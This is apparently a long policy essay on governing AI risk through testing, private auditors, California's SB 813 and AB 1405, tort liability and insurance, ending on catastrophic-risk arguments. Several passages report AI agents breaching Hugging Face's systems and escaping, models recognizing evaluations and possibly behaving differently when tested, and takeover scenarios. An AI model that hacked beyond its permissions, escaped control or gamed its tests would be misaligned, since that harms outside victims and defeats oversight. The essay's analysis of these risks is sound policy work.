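Volkswagen wrote software that recognized an emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, which hardly moves when a car is on rollers. The software ran the emissions controls fully during a test and reduced them on the road. The Environmental Protection Agency said in September 2015 that the cars emitted up to 40 times the limit in ordinary driving. Volkswagen had sold them in the United States since the 2009 model year, and about 11 million cars worldwide contained such software.

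Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the problem by using portable instruments to measure cars' emissions on the road. In 2014, they reported that one Volkswagen exceeded the limit by 15 to 35 times. The company blamed technical faults for more than a year and admitted the truth only after regulators threatened to withhold approval of its next models.

Makers of heavy truck engines had done something similar in the 1990s. Coglianese and Jennifer Nash compared the two scandals in "The Law of the Test" (2017). *The Mirage of Performance Based Regulations*, a summary of that paper by the software vendor Nimonik, concludes that performance-based standards can backfire badly. A company that is judged by a test can gain more by studying the test than by making a cleaner engine.

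An AI system might behave differently when tested even if nobody at the company intended it to. "Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated" (Needham et al., 2025) found that leading models could distinguish test conversations from real ones much better than chance, although less well than people could. A model that recognizes a test won't necessarily cheat on it, but a regulator who relied on one fixed test would need an equivalent of the West Virginia road trial, to compare the test results with the system's behavior in ordinary use.

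### One in a billion

Supporters of outcome-based rules often point to aviation. Montgomery and McLaughlin, for example, use the Federal Aviation Administration as a case study of how an agency can move from prescribing designs to requiring performance. An airliner's maker must show that any system failure that could cause a catastrophe has a probability of around one in a billion per flight hour.

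Regulators derived this number from experience. Serious accidents had happened about once per million flight hours, and system failures had caused about a tenth of them. Regulators then assumed that an airliner might have 100 possible system failures that could cause a catastrophe. To keep the total at its historical level, each failure could have a probability of no more than 10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100, or 10⁻⁹, per flight hour.

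Aircraft makers cannot prove by flying that a failure happens less than once in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, they would need about 3 billion hours without the failure, which would take 1,000 aircraft flying 3,000 hours a year 1,000 years. Engineers instead measure how often individual parts fail and calculate how the failures combine. If two independent systems each fail once in 100,000 hours on average, the chance that both fail in a given hour is 1 in 10 billion.

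This calculation does not work for software, which doesn't wear out and contains the same mistakes in every copy. Aviation authorities therefore rely on a management rule for software, the part of an airliner that most resembles an AI system. They check that the maker followed a demanding development process, with more steps for more critical programs, and don't ask for a failure probability.

Even a calculation about hardware depends on its assumptions. Boeing assumed that pilots of the 737 MAX would respond within seconds if a flight-control feature wrongly pushed the nose down, so it rated the failure as less than catastrophic. The feature contributed to two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people.

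A risk tolerance for AI would need a different unit and a different method of calculation. At a service that handles a billion requests a day, a limit of one catastrophe per billion requests would allow about one a day. Legislators could set a limit per year instead, but nobody knows how to calculate whether a model meets it. Informed people disagree widely about the probability of an AI catastrophe, and few components of a model have known failure rates that an engineer could combine.

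Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung concluded in "Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI" (2024) that risk estimates were too unreliable to be the only basis for deciding whether a company should release a model. They suggested using a risk limit to help choose which capabilities should require safeguards. Similarly, companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice must define tiers of systemic risk in terms of what a model can do.

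### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Britain required safety cases for offshore oil platforms after an explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. The operator has to make the argument, and the regulator looks for flaws in it.

A safety case for an AI model might begin with the claim that the model won't help an amateur make a biological weapon. The developer would divide this into smaller claims, for instance that the model lacks the necessary knowledge, or that filters stop it from sharing what it knows. Each smaller claim would need its own evidence. "Safety Cases" (Clymer et al., 2024) describes four broad arguments a developer can make: that its system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would stop it, that it would behave well even though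 it could do harm, or that credible AI advisers have judged it safe.

This format can accommodate new designs better than a fixed list of tests, because the developer may offer whatever argument fits. But a regulator needs enough expertise to reject a bad argument. In 2006, a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the people who prepared the Nimrod's safety case had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. They had treated the work as paperwork and missed the hazard that probably caused the fire.

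### Tests that stand in for a catastrophe

A regulator can enforce an exhaust limit by measuring exhaust. To prevent catastrophes, it has to act before any occur, so it must measure something else. If the concern is that a model makes a biological attack more likely, officials might measure whether amateurs with access to the model do better at laboratory work than amateurs without it. That trial is slow and expensive, so developers often test the model with written questions instead.

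Each substitution makes the test easier to run and less informative. On the Virology Capabilities Test, published in 2025, OpenAI's o3 model answered 43.8 percent of the questions correctly, while expert virologists averaged 22.1 percent on questions chosen to match their specialties. The result is a good reason for concern, but the test doesn't measure how many more people could build a weapon with the model's help.

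The substitutes also bring assumptions about design back into the rule. A written test suits a system that answers in words. The unreadable system might not, so its developer would need to test its actions in a simulated laboratory or network. The continual learner's test results would need an expiry date, and the local system's results would no longer hold once a user altered a copy.

Even when a standard leaves the method open, the trigger that decides which models it covers can depend on how a system is built. In June 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for rules modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration, under which the government could block a model that failed to meet high safety standards. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), a legislative analysis, quotes his proposal that outside experts test models for cyberattacks, biological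 weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. These dangers could apply to many designs, but the duty would cover only models above a threshold of computing power, so a small, efficient lab could avoid the tests.

### Licensed private regulators

If tests have to change with the technology, someone has to update them. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed in "Regulatory Markets" (2023) that private companies do this. The government would decide what results it wanted and license several private regulators to achieve them. Each AI company would have to choose one but could switch, so the regulators would compete on cost and quality.

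*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a voluntary version of the scheme, with legal protection for developers who join. A government commission would license private bodies to write safety standards, certify developers who meet them and audit those developers once a year. A certified developer could not be sued in tort, the law of wrongful injury, if someone misused its model to cause harm. It would lose this protection if it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

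The protection would not cover harm from the developer's own use of a model. Ball gives the example of an internal model that escapes and injures outsiders, a case that resembles the Hugging Face breach. He also suggests weaker versions, such as ending full protection once property damage passes $500 million.

Ball expects private bodies to hire experts, raise money and adopt new technology faster than a government agency could. They could also specialize, with one writing standards for models that anyone can download and another for robots or biological models. That would help if AI designs diversified, because a new body could open without waiting for the legislature.

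Ball's plan, however, leaves the required outcome vague. At first, the private bodies would decide what counts as a high standard of care. He suggests that once legislators had better data, they could set targets, such as a number of incidents involving injury or property damage. Incident counts could work for fraud and other common harms, but for catastrophes the private bodies would have to rely on the same substitute tests as everyone else.

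### What SB 813 and AB 1405 enacted

California considered a law similar to Ball's proposal, but passed something much weaker. CIO Dive reports that Newsom signed two bills on the outside evaluation of AI, SB 813 and AB 1405, on September 9, 2026. Fathom, where Ball was a fellow when he wrote his paper, sponsored SB 813.

Legislators removed the legal protection in stages, as the bill history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows. An early version would have let a developer defeat a lawsuit over injury or property damage by showing that a licensed body had certified its model. Under the next version, a court would only have presumed that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, and the injured person could have proved otherwise. Legislators later removed both provisions. Under the enacted text, an audit that follows an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit.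 A developer can use the audit as evidence of care, but a court can still find the developer liable.

The bill also lost its required outcome. In July 2026, it still provided for an advanced safety standard under which a system had to achieve "demonstrable outcomes", according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, but the enacted law contains no such standard. Under the law, the state's Government Operations Agency must publish criteria by January 1, 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. Each applicant proposes its own benchmarks and methods, and developers do not have to hire any of these organizations.

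AB 1405 regulates auditors. From January 1, 2029, anyone who sells or conducts an audit of the internal controls a company needs to comply with state AI law must first register with the agency, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Auditors may not examine their own work or have interests that would impair their independence. They must state what they did not assess and keep their evidence for ten years. The agency can remove an auditor from the registry for a violation, after giving it a chance to fix the problem. Licensed accountants who follow their profession's rules are exempt from some of these requirements, and the accountancy board investigates complaints about them.

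Both laws define AI broadly and set no computing threshold, so changing a system's design would hardly affect whether they cover it. But they impose duties on auditors and the state, and don't require AI companies to undergo audits. Illinois's SB 315 will require such audits from 2028. A federal discussion draft from June 2026, the Great American AI Act, would go further by making large developers hire a licensed verification organization twice a year.

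There is a case for regulating auditors before requiring audits. Business groups told California legislators that the AI auditing industry was "virtually non-existent" and had no common standards. If the state had required audits immediately, many companies might have bought worthless ones.

### Competition between lenient certifiers

When companies choose who certifies them, they may choose the least demanding certifier. "Customer-Driven Misconduct" (Bennett and colleagues, 2013) found this pattern in New York's vehicle emissions tests. Private garages with more competitors nearby passed more cars, and drivers whose cars failed were more likely to go elsewhere the next time.

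Ball would deter lax certification by making a certifier's clients share the consequences. If a certifier ignored one developer's failures and a major harm followed, the government could revoke its license, and every developer it had certified would lose protection from lawsuits. Careful companies would therefore have a reason to avoid a certifier known for leniency. Ball also points out that a single government regulator can be captured, meaning it comes to serve the industry it oversees or another interest group. To keep private certifiers independent, he suggests limiting how many of their staff come from AI companies and requiring employees to sell their shares.

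The threat of revocation might deter a small certifier. It is less convincing if most leading developers use the same certifier, because officials would hesitate to remove protection from all of them at once. Ball calls revocation a blunt instrument and would reserve it for serious misconduct. The threat is weaker still in California, where SB 813 gives developers no protection from lawsuits. A developer whose verification organization had its designation revoked would therefore lose little beyond some credibility.

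Officials could instead change who chooses and pays the auditor. "Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors" (Duflo et al., 2013) reports a test of this with 473 factories in Gujarat, India. Under the usual system, factories hired their own pollution auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a factory complied, and the factories reduced their pollution.

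California has adopted only a small part of this approach. A verification organization may not accept a fee that depends on its findings, but the company it assesses can still choose it, pay it and decide whether to hire it again. The state could assign auditors and pay them from a common fund, but it would need a new law to raise the money, because AB 1405 limits registration fees to the cost of running the registry.

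## Liability for harm

A developer that passes an audit under California's SB 813 can still lose a lawsuit if its system injures someone. The prospect of paying damages is meant to make the developer careful, while leaving it free to choose its precautions. But this incentive is weaker if the developer doesn't expect to have to pay.

### What a firm gains from being careful

Economists describe this incentive with a model. A firm spends an amount *x* on care. An accident would cause harm *h*, and its probability, *p(x)*, falls as the firm spends more. The total expected cost to society is *x* + *p(x)h*. If the firm must pay for all the harm, it faces this same total, so it will choose the level of care that minimizes it. It keeps spending until another dollar of care would prevent less than a dollar of expected harm.

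*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) considers firms that cannot pay in full for the harm they cause, which lawyers call judgment-proof. If a firm's assets, *w*, are smaller than *h*, it can lose only *w*, so it minimizes *x* + *p(x)w* and takes too little care.

Suppose that spending $200 million on extra care would cut the chance of a $100 billion harm from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. That would reduce the expected harm to society by $500 million, so the money would be well spent. But a firm with $10 billion at stake would reduce its own expected loss by only $50 million, so it would not spend the money. The extra care would pay for itself only if the firm had more than $40 billion at stake.

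The same firm may also start projects it should abandon. It would go ahead with a project that would earn $600 million because its own expected loss is $100 million, even though the expected harm to everyone, without the extra care, is $1 billion.

Once a possible harm is large enough to bankrupt a firm, liability gives the firm no added reason to prevent a harm ten times larger. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* gives the example of an AI system that kills a million people, for which compensation would bankrupt the developer and exhaust any plausible insurance.

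The model leaves out reputation and the conscience of the people who run the firm. A developer that expects large future profits also has more to lose than its present assets. But a wealthy parent company can put a dangerous project in a subsidiary with few assets, and courts usually don't make a parent pay its subsidiary's debts.

### Negligence, strict liability and defective products

A company can be liable for harm under several legal rules. Keith (2026), in *Panel*, writes that an injured person claiming negligence generally has to show that the company owed a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable precautions, and that this failure caused a legally recognized injury. Under strict liability, the company pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful.

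Negligence can make a judgment-proof firm more careful than strict liability would, because a firm that takes reasonable care owes nothing. Suppose a court would consider the $200 million precaution in the example reasonable. A firm that takes it pays $200 million and faces no liability, while a firm that doesn't take it faces a 1 percent chance of losing its assets. The precaution is therefore worthwhile for any firm with more than $20 billion in assets, half the figure under strict liability, but a firm with $10 billion still won't take it.

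That advantage disappears if the court can't tell whether the company was careful. Judges often look at what others in the industry do, but common practice is not a complete defense. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) describe a 1932 case in which a court faulted a tugboat for having no working radio receiver, although most tugboats had none. A receiver was cheap compared with the cargo it could have saved. Kierans and colleagues argue that courts could similarly use voluntary AI standards as evidence of reasonable care.

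American courts apply strict liability to abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting or keeping wild animals. Porcaro argues in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* that the same rule should apply to advanced AI. Courts generally don't apply it to activities in common use, so an AI company would point to the millions of people who use chatbots every day. The rule might fit better with training very capable models, which few companies do.

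Product liability is partly strict. A manufacturer is liable if a defect in its product injured someone, even if the manufacturer was careful. In many American states, though, a person who claims that a design was defective must show that a reasonable alternative design would have been safer, which comes close to proving negligence.

All of these rules require proof that the system caused the harm, which may be difficult to get if the system is opaque. Suppose a fraudster uses an AI model to write a letter that tricks a pensioner. The developer can argue that the fraudster would have succeeded without the model and that the crime was the fraudster's own choice. If the pensioner blames a missing safeguard, she needs the developer's logs, an expert who can interpret them, and perhaps a saved copy of the model to test. Under strict liability she would not have to prove fault, but she would still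 have to show that the model caused her loss.

### The new European rules

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies from December 9, 2026, makes some of this easier. It treats software, including AI, as a product. Companies that make a defective product or component must compensate people for death, injury, medically recognized psychological harm and certain losses of property or data. A judge can order a company to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the injured person only has to show that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely. The judge must then presume it, and the company can try to disprove it.

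The directive also lets a court consider a system's ability to keep learning when deciding whether it was defective. A manufacturer can be responsible for a defect that appears after sale, while the manufacturer still controls the product through updates. In most countries, however, a manufacturer can escape liability by proving that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. A developer of poorly understood systems might use that defense often.

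Only people, not companies, can claim under the directive, and it does not cover property used solely for business. The directive would therefore not have helped Hugging Face recover the cost of the July 2026 breach.

The European Commission proposed a companion law in 2022, the AI Liability Directive, to help people bring negligence claims under national law. In some cases, courts would have presumed that a company's fault had caused what its AI system did. The Commission abandoned the proposal in early 2025, so people whose losses fall outside the product rules still depend on national laws, which vary.

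### American lawsuits and hacking law

American courts are still deciding whether an AI application is a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued after her teenage son, who had talked about suicide with a chatbot, killed himself. Her claims included strict product liability, negligence and breach of Florida's consumer protection law (Saunders-Medina, 2025, *Tort Liability and Governance for Artificial Intelligence*). In May 2025, a federal judge let the product claims continue where they concerned the application's design. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the decision.

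It is even less clear which law applies when an AI agent breaks into another company's computers. An employer generally has to pay for wrongs its employees commit as part of their work. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, has pointed out that OpenAI would be liable if a human employee had broken into Hugging Face, according to The Straits Times' *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* Courts have no settled equivalent rule for software agents.

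The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, applies to people who intentionally access a computer without authorization. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Leonard Bailey, a former head of a Justice Department cybersecurity unit, would not bring charges for these breaches under the current law. Prosecutors must show that a defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorized, and no one at the companies told the agents to attack. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who advises on AI, told Johnson that this defense gets weaker with every incident because developers now know what their agents can do.

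In *AI Gone Rogue*, the defense lawyers Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) see a plausible case against a company that switches off safeguards and leaves a capable model connected to outside networks. They rely on a provision against recklessly causing damage. They also cite the 1991 decision that upheld Robert Morris's conviction for releasing a program that spread itself across the early internet, and a 2021 case in which a court let car owners sue Porsche over damage from a software update.

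This argument has a gap, because the provision punishes reckless damage only if the defendant accessed the computer intentionally. Morris meant his program to enter other people's computers, and Porsche deliberately sent the update to its customers' cars, but OpenAI did not intend its agents to attack Hugging Face. The act also bars civil suits under it for negligent software design, which is what a victim would most naturally allege.

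Hacking law is easier to apply when the company knows where its agent is going. In March 2026, a federal judge stopped the AI company Perplexity from using its shopping agent on Amazon, according to a commentary by the lawyer Zefang Wu. Truth on the Market's *WarGames, Shopping Bots, and the Statute Trap* reports that the judge found "strong evidence" that Perplexity had violated federal and California law. Perplexity appealed the decision.

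California law may offer another way to hold OpenAI liable. On September 29, 2026, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued the company under the state's computer crime law over the Hugging Face breach, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). The suit cites a statute, in force since January, that bars defendants from arguing in their defense that their AI "autonomously caused the harm". The statute removes only that defense, so OpenAI can still dispute whether it acted knowingly, and whether it caused or could have foreseen the harm. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". Hugging Face said in July that it was not planning to sue at that time.

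*Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?* (Sokhansanj, 2026) suggests that Congress may need to act, because hacking law assumes that a human intended the break-in. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have proposed the AI Agent Accountability Act to fill this gap. The bill would make a developer civilly and criminally liable if it knew or had reason to know that its agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. Someone who knowingly ran an agent would be liable if the agent recklessly caused damage, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*. The bill was still pending in November. It doesn't define agents by model size, but courts would have to decide what it means for an agent, rather than its operator, to be reckless.

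### Punitive damages for disasters that nobody could pay for

Even a law that covered every AI accident would not solve the judgment-proof problem. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in disasters too large for compensation to be feasible, which he calls uninsurable risks. He proposes making developers pay for these risks in advance, through extra damages in smaller cases that reveal the same danger.

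According to *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, the aim is for developers' expected payments to roughly equal the harm they expect to cause. In a simplified version, let *q* be the chance that a system causes a disaster too large for the developer to pay for, *H* the harm from that disaster, and *r* the chance of a smaller accident that leads to a successful lawsuit. If a court adds *qH/r* to the ordinary damages in the smaller case, the developer's expected extra payment is *r* × *qH/r* = *qH*, the expected harm from the disaster.

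Suppose, hypothetically, that a system has a one in 10,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of harm, an expected loss of $1 billion. It also has a one in ten chance of causing a related accident that does $50 million of damage. After the smaller accident, the developer would owe $50 million in compensation and $10 billion in punitive damages. A precaution that halved both risks would save the developer about half a billion dollars in expected payments, even though it could never pay for the disaster itself.

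*Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* identifies two obstacles in American law. Victims usually have to prove negligence, and courts allow punitive damages only in limited circumstances. Weil would therefore apply strict liability and make punitive damages more widely available. He would also have to deal with the Supreme Court's 2003 decision in *State Farm v. Campbell*, because the punitive damages in the example are 200 times the compensation, and the Court said that more than nine times will rarely be constitutional.

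The calculation also depends on the chance of disaster, which nobody knows. If it were one in a million, the punitive damages would be $100 million, and if it were one in 1,000, they would be $100 billion. Competent experts could defend estimates that far apart, and a jury would have to choose between them. Weil hopes technical researchers can improve the estimates, but the previous sections give little reason to expect agreement soon.

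A developer might also respond by preventing the small accidents and leaving the disaster as likely as before. For instance, it could stop its agents from touching the websites of companies that tend to sue, without making it any harder for the agents to escape. Weil acknowledges this problem in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* and would base the damages heavily on how far preventing the smaller harm also tends to reduce the larger risk. This correction is right in principle, but it gives the court one more uncertain quantity to estimate.

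Some dangers may not produce a suitable lawsuit. If an agent escapes but is caught before it harms anyone, the incident could reveal a lot about the risk, as near misses do at nuclear plants, but there would be no injured person to sue. The prospect of $10 billion in punitive damages would also give a developer a much stronger reason to hide an accident. Under the earlier reporting model, with a $1 million penalty for concealment, hiding it would save money on average unless the chance of discovery was above about 99.99 percent.

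Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung think liability should mostly fill gaps until there is proper regulation. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) replies that liability addresses the main problem directly because it makes developers bear the risks they impose on others. His argument is strong for harms that companies can pay for. For larger harms, it depends on judges and juries who may lack technical training, which the panelists in Saunders-Medina's report also saw as a weakness of relying on courts.

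### Compulsory insurance and pooled cover

A $10 billion award would take everything the firm in the $100 billion example owns, so even punitive damages work only if someone else guarantees payment. An insurer is the obvious candidate, but judgment-proof firms have little reason to buy full insurance voluntarily. A fair premium for a 1 percent risk of the $100 billion harm would be $1 billion a year. Without insurance, the firm expects to lose only $100 million a year, so nine-tenths of the premium would cover losses that would otherwise fall on the victims.

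The government could make insurance compulsory. Shavell (2005) found in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* that the effect on safety depends on whether insurers can observe how careful their clients are. The table applies his reasoning to the example and adds a legal cap of $16 billion for comparison. The last row is for a firm wealthy enough to pay up to the cap.

| Arrangement | Expected cost without the extra care | Expected cost with it | Does the firm take the care? |
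|---|---|---|---|
| No insurance, $10 billion in assets | $100 million | $250 million | No |
| Full insurance, premium depends on care | $1 billion | $700 million | Yes |
| Full insurance, insurer can't observe care | $1 billion | $1.2 billion | No |
| Liability capped at $16 billion | $160 million | $280 million | No |

Insurance can therefore solve the problem or make it worse. If the insurer charges the same premium whatever the firm does, the firm has even less reason to be careful than without insurance. Shavell also considered requiring firms to have a minimum amount of assets. This keeps out the firms with the least to lose and doesn't reduce the care of those that remain, but it also excludes some small firms whose work would be worth the risk. Compulsory insurance can also exclude firms that cannot afford the premium.

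Insurers can require clients to document, test and monitor their systems, as Saunders-Medina's panelists pointed out. They can do this well for fires or car crashes because they have data on thousands of past losses. AI has no comparable record of catastrophes, so an insurer may not know which precautions justify a lower premium. In a February 2026 talk announced by Harvard College (2026), Weil proposed compulsory insurance, with the required coverage rising with a model's dangerous capabilities. If AI design changed, this requirement would hold up better than a rule based on computing power, but someone would first have to measure the capabilities.

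The insurance available today is small compared with the harms in question. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had insurance of up to $300 million for new kinds of AI risk, though one source said the figure was much lower. A payout of $300 million would cover 0.3 percent of a $100 billion harm. Since January 2026, the insurance data company Verisk has offered American insurers standard wording for excluding generative AI from general business policies. Specialist firms sell AI insurance, but mostly for ordinary failures such as a chatbot giving customers wrong information.

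Companies in an industry can share the cost of a serious accident, as American nuclear operators do. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, each nuclear plant carries insurance, and after a serious accident every reactor's operator must contribute to a common fund. Together these provide about $16 billion. Each company has a reason to care about safety at the others' plants, because it would help pay for their accidents. According to Keith, panelists in October 2026 discussed a similar arrangement for AI.

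The act also caps what the industry owes but, as Kierans and colleagues point out, does not limit the harm an accident can do. Japan's government has put the cost of the 2011 Fukushima disaster at more than 20 trillion yen, well over $100 billion. In Shavell's model, a cap affects a company exactly as a shortage of assets does, which is why the $16 billion cap in the table does not produce the extra care. An AI pool would probably also have fewer members than the nuclear one, and a single flaw in software they all used could affect several of them at once.

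There is still a case for limiting liability, because a company that fears unlimited claims may withhold a useful product or leave the business. Ball's proposal would protect certified developers when customers misuse their models. A 2025 Senate bill, the RISE Act, would give developers some immunity when professionals such as doctors rely on their tools, if the developers publish technical information about those tools. Developers also try to limit their liability by contract. One large provider's terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes, according to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026). This can shift costs between the two companies, but it doesn't stop an injured third party from suing the provider.

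### Does liability make people safer?

Research on other industries suggests that liability changes behavior, though not always in the intended direction. American makers of small aircraft shipped almost 18,000 planes in 1978 and fewer than 1,000 in 1994, and they blamed lawsuits for much of the decline. In 1994, Congress barred most product liability claims over aircraft more than 18 years old. "Product Liability and Moral Hazard" (2012), by Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok, compares the accident records of small aircraft before and after they reached that age.

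The probability of an accident fell by about 14 percent after manufacturers' liability ended, whereas accidents should have risen if that liability had been the main source of safety. Helland and Tabarrok also found signs that owners and pilots became more careful once they could no longer expect compensation from the manufacturer.

The finding is a warning about AI products whose users control much of the risk. If a hospital knows that the developer will pay for every mistake, it may check the system's advice less carefully. But strangers whose computers an agent attacks can do less to protect themselves, and the victims of an AI-assisted epidemic could do almost nothing. The study also can't show whether liability improves new designs, because manufacturers had designed and built these aircraft at least 18 years earlier.

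Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia found in 2004 that reducing liability could make people less careful. They compared American states from 1970 to 1998, a period when some adopted no-fault laws that limited drivers' liability. They estimated that these laws raised traffic deaths by about 6 percent. They also found that traffic deaths rose when more drivers had insurance, as Shavell's model predicts if insurers cannot see how carefully their clients drive.

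A rule prevented American service members from suing over treatment in military hospitals. Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber found in 2019 that the hospitals spent about 5 percent less on inpatients who couldn't sue, with no measurable harm to their health. Some of the care that doctors provide under the threat of a lawsuit may therefore protect the doctors more than the patients. An AI developer might similarly pay for warnings and paperwork that look good in court.

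Two studies also provide direct evidence on judgment-proof firms. Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins estimated in 1990 that attempts to avoid liability for long-term hazards had increased the number of small American corporations by roughly 20 percent between 1967 and 1980. Judson Boomhower's "Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow" (2019) examined a Texas rule that made oil and gas producers post financial guarantees. Small producers then caused less environmental damage and produced less oil, while large ones hardly changed. This is the best evidence here for compulsory cover, but Texas officials knew what it costs to seal an abandoned well, and nobody can price an AI catastrophe that way.

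### Liability under a change of design

Harm triggers liability, so a court doesn't need to define a model or count the operations used in training. The duty to take reasonable care can also apply to any design. A liability rule is therefore less likely than most AI laws to become obsolete, but it works only if the harm has a traceable cause, the defendant can pay and the court can enforce its decision.

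The small efficient lab would be liable from its first accident, even though it is far below every computing threshold. But it spends only $50 million a year, so a large damages award would bankrupt it. Compulsory insurance could guarantee more money for victims, but officials would have to find the lab before the accident to enforce the requirement.

A victim of the continual learner might have to show what one copy had learned by the day of the injury. The European directive's rules on disclosure and products that keep learning would help a person who sued in Europe. An American company that sued over lost business would have neither advantage. Strict liability would help the victim of the unreadable system, because nobody would have to reconstruct what the system was planning or show which precaution its developer should have taken. She would still have to show that the system caused her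 injury, but records of its actions could be enough.

Tracing the cause is hardest for the local system. *The Agents are Escaping* points out that it took ten days to establish who was responsible for the Hugging Face breach, even with a large company behind the agents. An altered copy on a home computer might leave no useful trail, and its owner might be unable to pay damages. The victim could sue the original developer, who would answer that strangers had changed the system. The European directive can treat someone who substantially modifies a product as its manufacturer, which gives the victim another defendant, though that person may also be unable to pay. The directive also excludes free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially.

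Liability depends on a working court, but this matters only in the most extreme cases. If an AI disaster destroyed the legal system or killed everyone who could sue, the developer would never have to pay. A developer that knew this would have no financial reason to insure against the disaster, and its insurer would have no reason to charge for the risk. Only payments the developer had to make beforehand, such as Weil's punitive damages or a charge based on the estimated risk, could affect its decision.

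## Whether these tools act too late for irreversible harm

Critics object that most of the six tools may act too late to prevent irreversible harm. Liability, for example, would have no force after a disaster that destroyed the courts. Officials and companies learn from what has already gone wrong, and some mistakes may leave nobody able to apply the lesson.

### The argument and its premises

The objection rests on three premises.

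1. Developers and officials use the tools to learn from events, such as an accident, a complaint or an agent's escape from a test.
2. Some catastrophes allow no second attempt, because they would kill everyone or leave the survivors unable to correct the mistake.
3. No smaller event would give enough warning of such a catastrophe in time.

If all three premises are true, the tools cannot prevent the worst outcomes. People rarely state the third, although most of the disagreement is about it. If smaller accidents reliably came first, the lack of a second attempt would matter much less.

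Nick Bostrom gave an early statement of the second premise in *Existential Risks* (2002). He defined an existential risk as one that could wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically limit its potential. People learned to manage fires, epidemics and car crashes by trial and error, but Bostrom called this reactive approach "unworkable" for existential risks. One of his examples is the first atomic bomb test in 1945, which some physicists had worried might ignite the atmosphere. Their colleagues calculated beforehand that it would not. If the calculation had been wrong, monitoring the test would not have helped. The physicists could rely on a calculation because they understood the nuclear reactions involved, but nobody has a comparable theory of how an advanced AI system will behave.

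Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, apply the argument to AI in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that engineers can safely experiment on an AI system only while it is too weak to overpower humanity. The engineers' methods must still work on the first system strong enough to do so, when a failure can no longer be corrected. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but can't bring back for repairs.

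Their argument also gives a reason to doubt tests before release, because a weak system's good behavior in a test may be poor evidence of how a stronger one will behave. The argument depends on how sharply behavior changes as systems become more capable, and there is no direct evidence about systems that nobody has built.

### A new design with little warning

In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes describes a future in which the third premise would hold. He does not expect language models ever to become superintelligent, meaning far better than people at almost everything. He expects someone to discover a different design that learns more like the human brain does. He guesses that a single gaming graphics chip would be enough to train a human-level version.

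Byrnes thinks getting from a system that seems irrelevant to a superintelligent one would take only 0 to 30 person-years of research, spread over two years at most. A small, efficient lab of forty people could do 30 person-years of work in nine months. He also expects the developers to reach superintelligence while they are still testing and exploring, before any release and perhaps before much internal use, so there would be no customers to complain and no product to monitor. He thinks knowing where all the giant data centers are would help governments only a little, because tens of thousands of people and groups might be able to train such a system.

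His main evidence is the human brain. Its basic design fits in the genome, yet it lets people learn to run companies and build rockets. He concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies with so much profit at stake, and he presents his numbers as guesses.

Readers of *Foom & Doom 1* raised serious objections. One noted that several alternatives to the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, perform about as well but not much better, which suggests that most gains come from scale. Another saw no reason to expect a much better design within ten years, since neuroscientists have long studied the brain without finding its central algorithm. A third replied that experiments are getting cheaper, and that a training run using about as much computation as a human brain does in a lifetime now costs about $200,000. Even so, this reader would not put the chance of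 human-level AI within ten years above about 25 percent on these grounds alone.

The scenario is therefore possible, but there is little direct evidence for it. If it happened, almost none of the six tools would give a warning. A worker might still speak up, but a law would have to cover such a small company and the worker would have to recognize the danger within months.

### The time available to react

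A tool that responds to events can prevent a catastrophe only if people finish responding before the harm becomes impossible to undo. In symbols, the condition is

detect + report + decide + act < *T*,

where each word stands for the time that step takes and *T* is the time from the first detectable sign to the point of no return.

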